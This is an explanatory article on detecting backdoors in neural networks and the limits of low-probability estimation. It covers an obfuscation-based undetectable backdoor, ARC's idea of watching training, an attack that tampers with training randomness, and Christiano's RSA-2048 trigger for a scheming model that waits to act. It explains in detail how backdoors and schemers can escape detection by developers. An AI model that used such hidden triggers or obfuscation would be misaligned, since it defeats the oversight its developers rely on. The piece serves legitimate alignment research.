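The attacker scrambles A to make f and C to make f*. A and B behave identically on every input, so the defender cannot tell their scrambled versions apart. B and C differ only in one stored bit, and the punctured key does not help anyone work out which value is correct, so the defender cannot tell the scrambled versions of B and C apart either. Therefore, even given the trigger, no polynomial-time strategy can distinguish f from f* noticeably better than random guessing.

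The two functions differ on one input in 2^n, which is far below the limit under which a defender with unlimited computing power can detect the backdoor. A defender can therefore fail to detect it only for lack of computing power.

Neural networks can compute essentially anything that circuits can, so under the same assumptions, no efficient method that uses only the finished weights can detect every backdoor. This limit applies to probes, distances between activations, heuristic explanations and any future methods.

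The key K would be a short and excellent explanation of a scrambled network. Anyone who had K could compute the correct output for the trigger and see that the network's answer was wrong. The theorem therefore does not contradict the no-coincidence principle, which concerns only whether explanations exist. It does show that the explanation cannot always be found by studying the weights.

This exact attack is unlikely to occur soon. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors based on this kind of obfuscation as far from practical, but the assumptions behind obfuscation as well founded. ARC does not expect ordinary training to produce such precise obfuscation, but thinks a network could easily become obfuscated in a looser sense. Most trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand.

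### Watching the training

ARC answers that a developer has more information than the defender in the game. The attacker needed K to build f*, so a defender who watched the attacker build it would also have K. Similarly, a developer who follows a network's training might record each piece of structure as it forms, before later training obscures it.

In Michael Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center, whenever the model learns a fact, the same fact should go into the advice given to the estimator. Suppose the model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and people don't know this. If the model then proposes using them, the estimated chance of catastrophe should rise, because the estimator also has that fact. Winer thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished network, but probably possible to extract them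 during training. He agrees that it is loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest.

No theorem or experiment supports the claim yet. ARC suggested a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computations, but only as a subject for future research. The example with K makes the task look easier than it is, because K is a single item whose use is obvious. A record of real training contains an enormous number of small weight changes, and nobody has a general method for turning these into advice.

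Watching the training may also fail to reveal a backdoor if the tampering happens outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who runs the agreed training algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The tampered numbers look random to any efficient test, so a client who watched every step of the training would see nothing wrong, and the backdoor cannot be detected even if the attacker reveals the numbers together with the weights and the data.

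This attack doesn't rule out ARC's plan, since a developer who trains a model in-house can generate the random numbers safely. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the numbers or have several servers generate them jointly. The attack also concerns detecting whether a network has a backdoor, which is harder than detecting whether a given input triggers one. For the easier task, Goldwasser and colleagues offer a partial defence, which averages the network's answers over noisy copies of the input. It works only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

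But the attack shows that a record of training has to cover the creation of the secret, wherever that happened. The same would apply if the training data contained a scrambled program and the network memorised it. The record would show the network copying the program but would not include the key, which would be on somebody else's computer.

### Triggers that nobody can sample

An example of Christiano's illustrates a further problem with low probability estimation. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes, published as a challenge to codebreakers. A schemer could decide to behave well until it sees the two primes, which nobody can yet find but which it can check with one multiplication.

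Ordinary adversarial training cannot remove this behaviour, because even someone who fully understood the schemer's plan could not write the input that triggers it. Estimating the behaviour's probability requires a distribution of inputs rather than a specific triggering input, but inputs drawn from any distribution people can write down will almost never contain the right primes. If every input included a random 1,024-bit number, about one input in 10^308 would contain one of them.

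Even a perfectly accurate estimator could therefore be useless, because it would correctly estimate a negligible chance of catastrophe on those inputs, and training to lower a number like 10^−308 would have no effect on the model. The schemer that waits until 2032 is easier to deal with, because anyone can write prompts that appear to come from that year.

The primes may not stay secret. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number in September using Claude and idle processors. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes progress towards factoring 1,024-bit numbers. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026, and estimates that it is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. If somebody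 factors it, the primes will be reported in the news, and a trigger that had a probability of nearly zero will suddenly appear in many of the model's inputs.

One proposed remedy is to let the tester change the model's internal state as well as its input. If the model contains a step that checks the primes, the tester could force the check to succeed and see what the model does. This test might make a harmless model look dangerous if it contains a step that predicts how a hostile opponent would act. The tester would also have to find the check, which the schemer could have obfuscated.

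David Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated forms of low probability estimation, but had not proposed one. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this difficulty because it examines the real input when it arrives, so nobody has to guess the primes beforehand. The detector would have to recognise the trigger before the model acted on it. If the check were obfuscated, the detector would also need whatever the developers had learned by watching the training.
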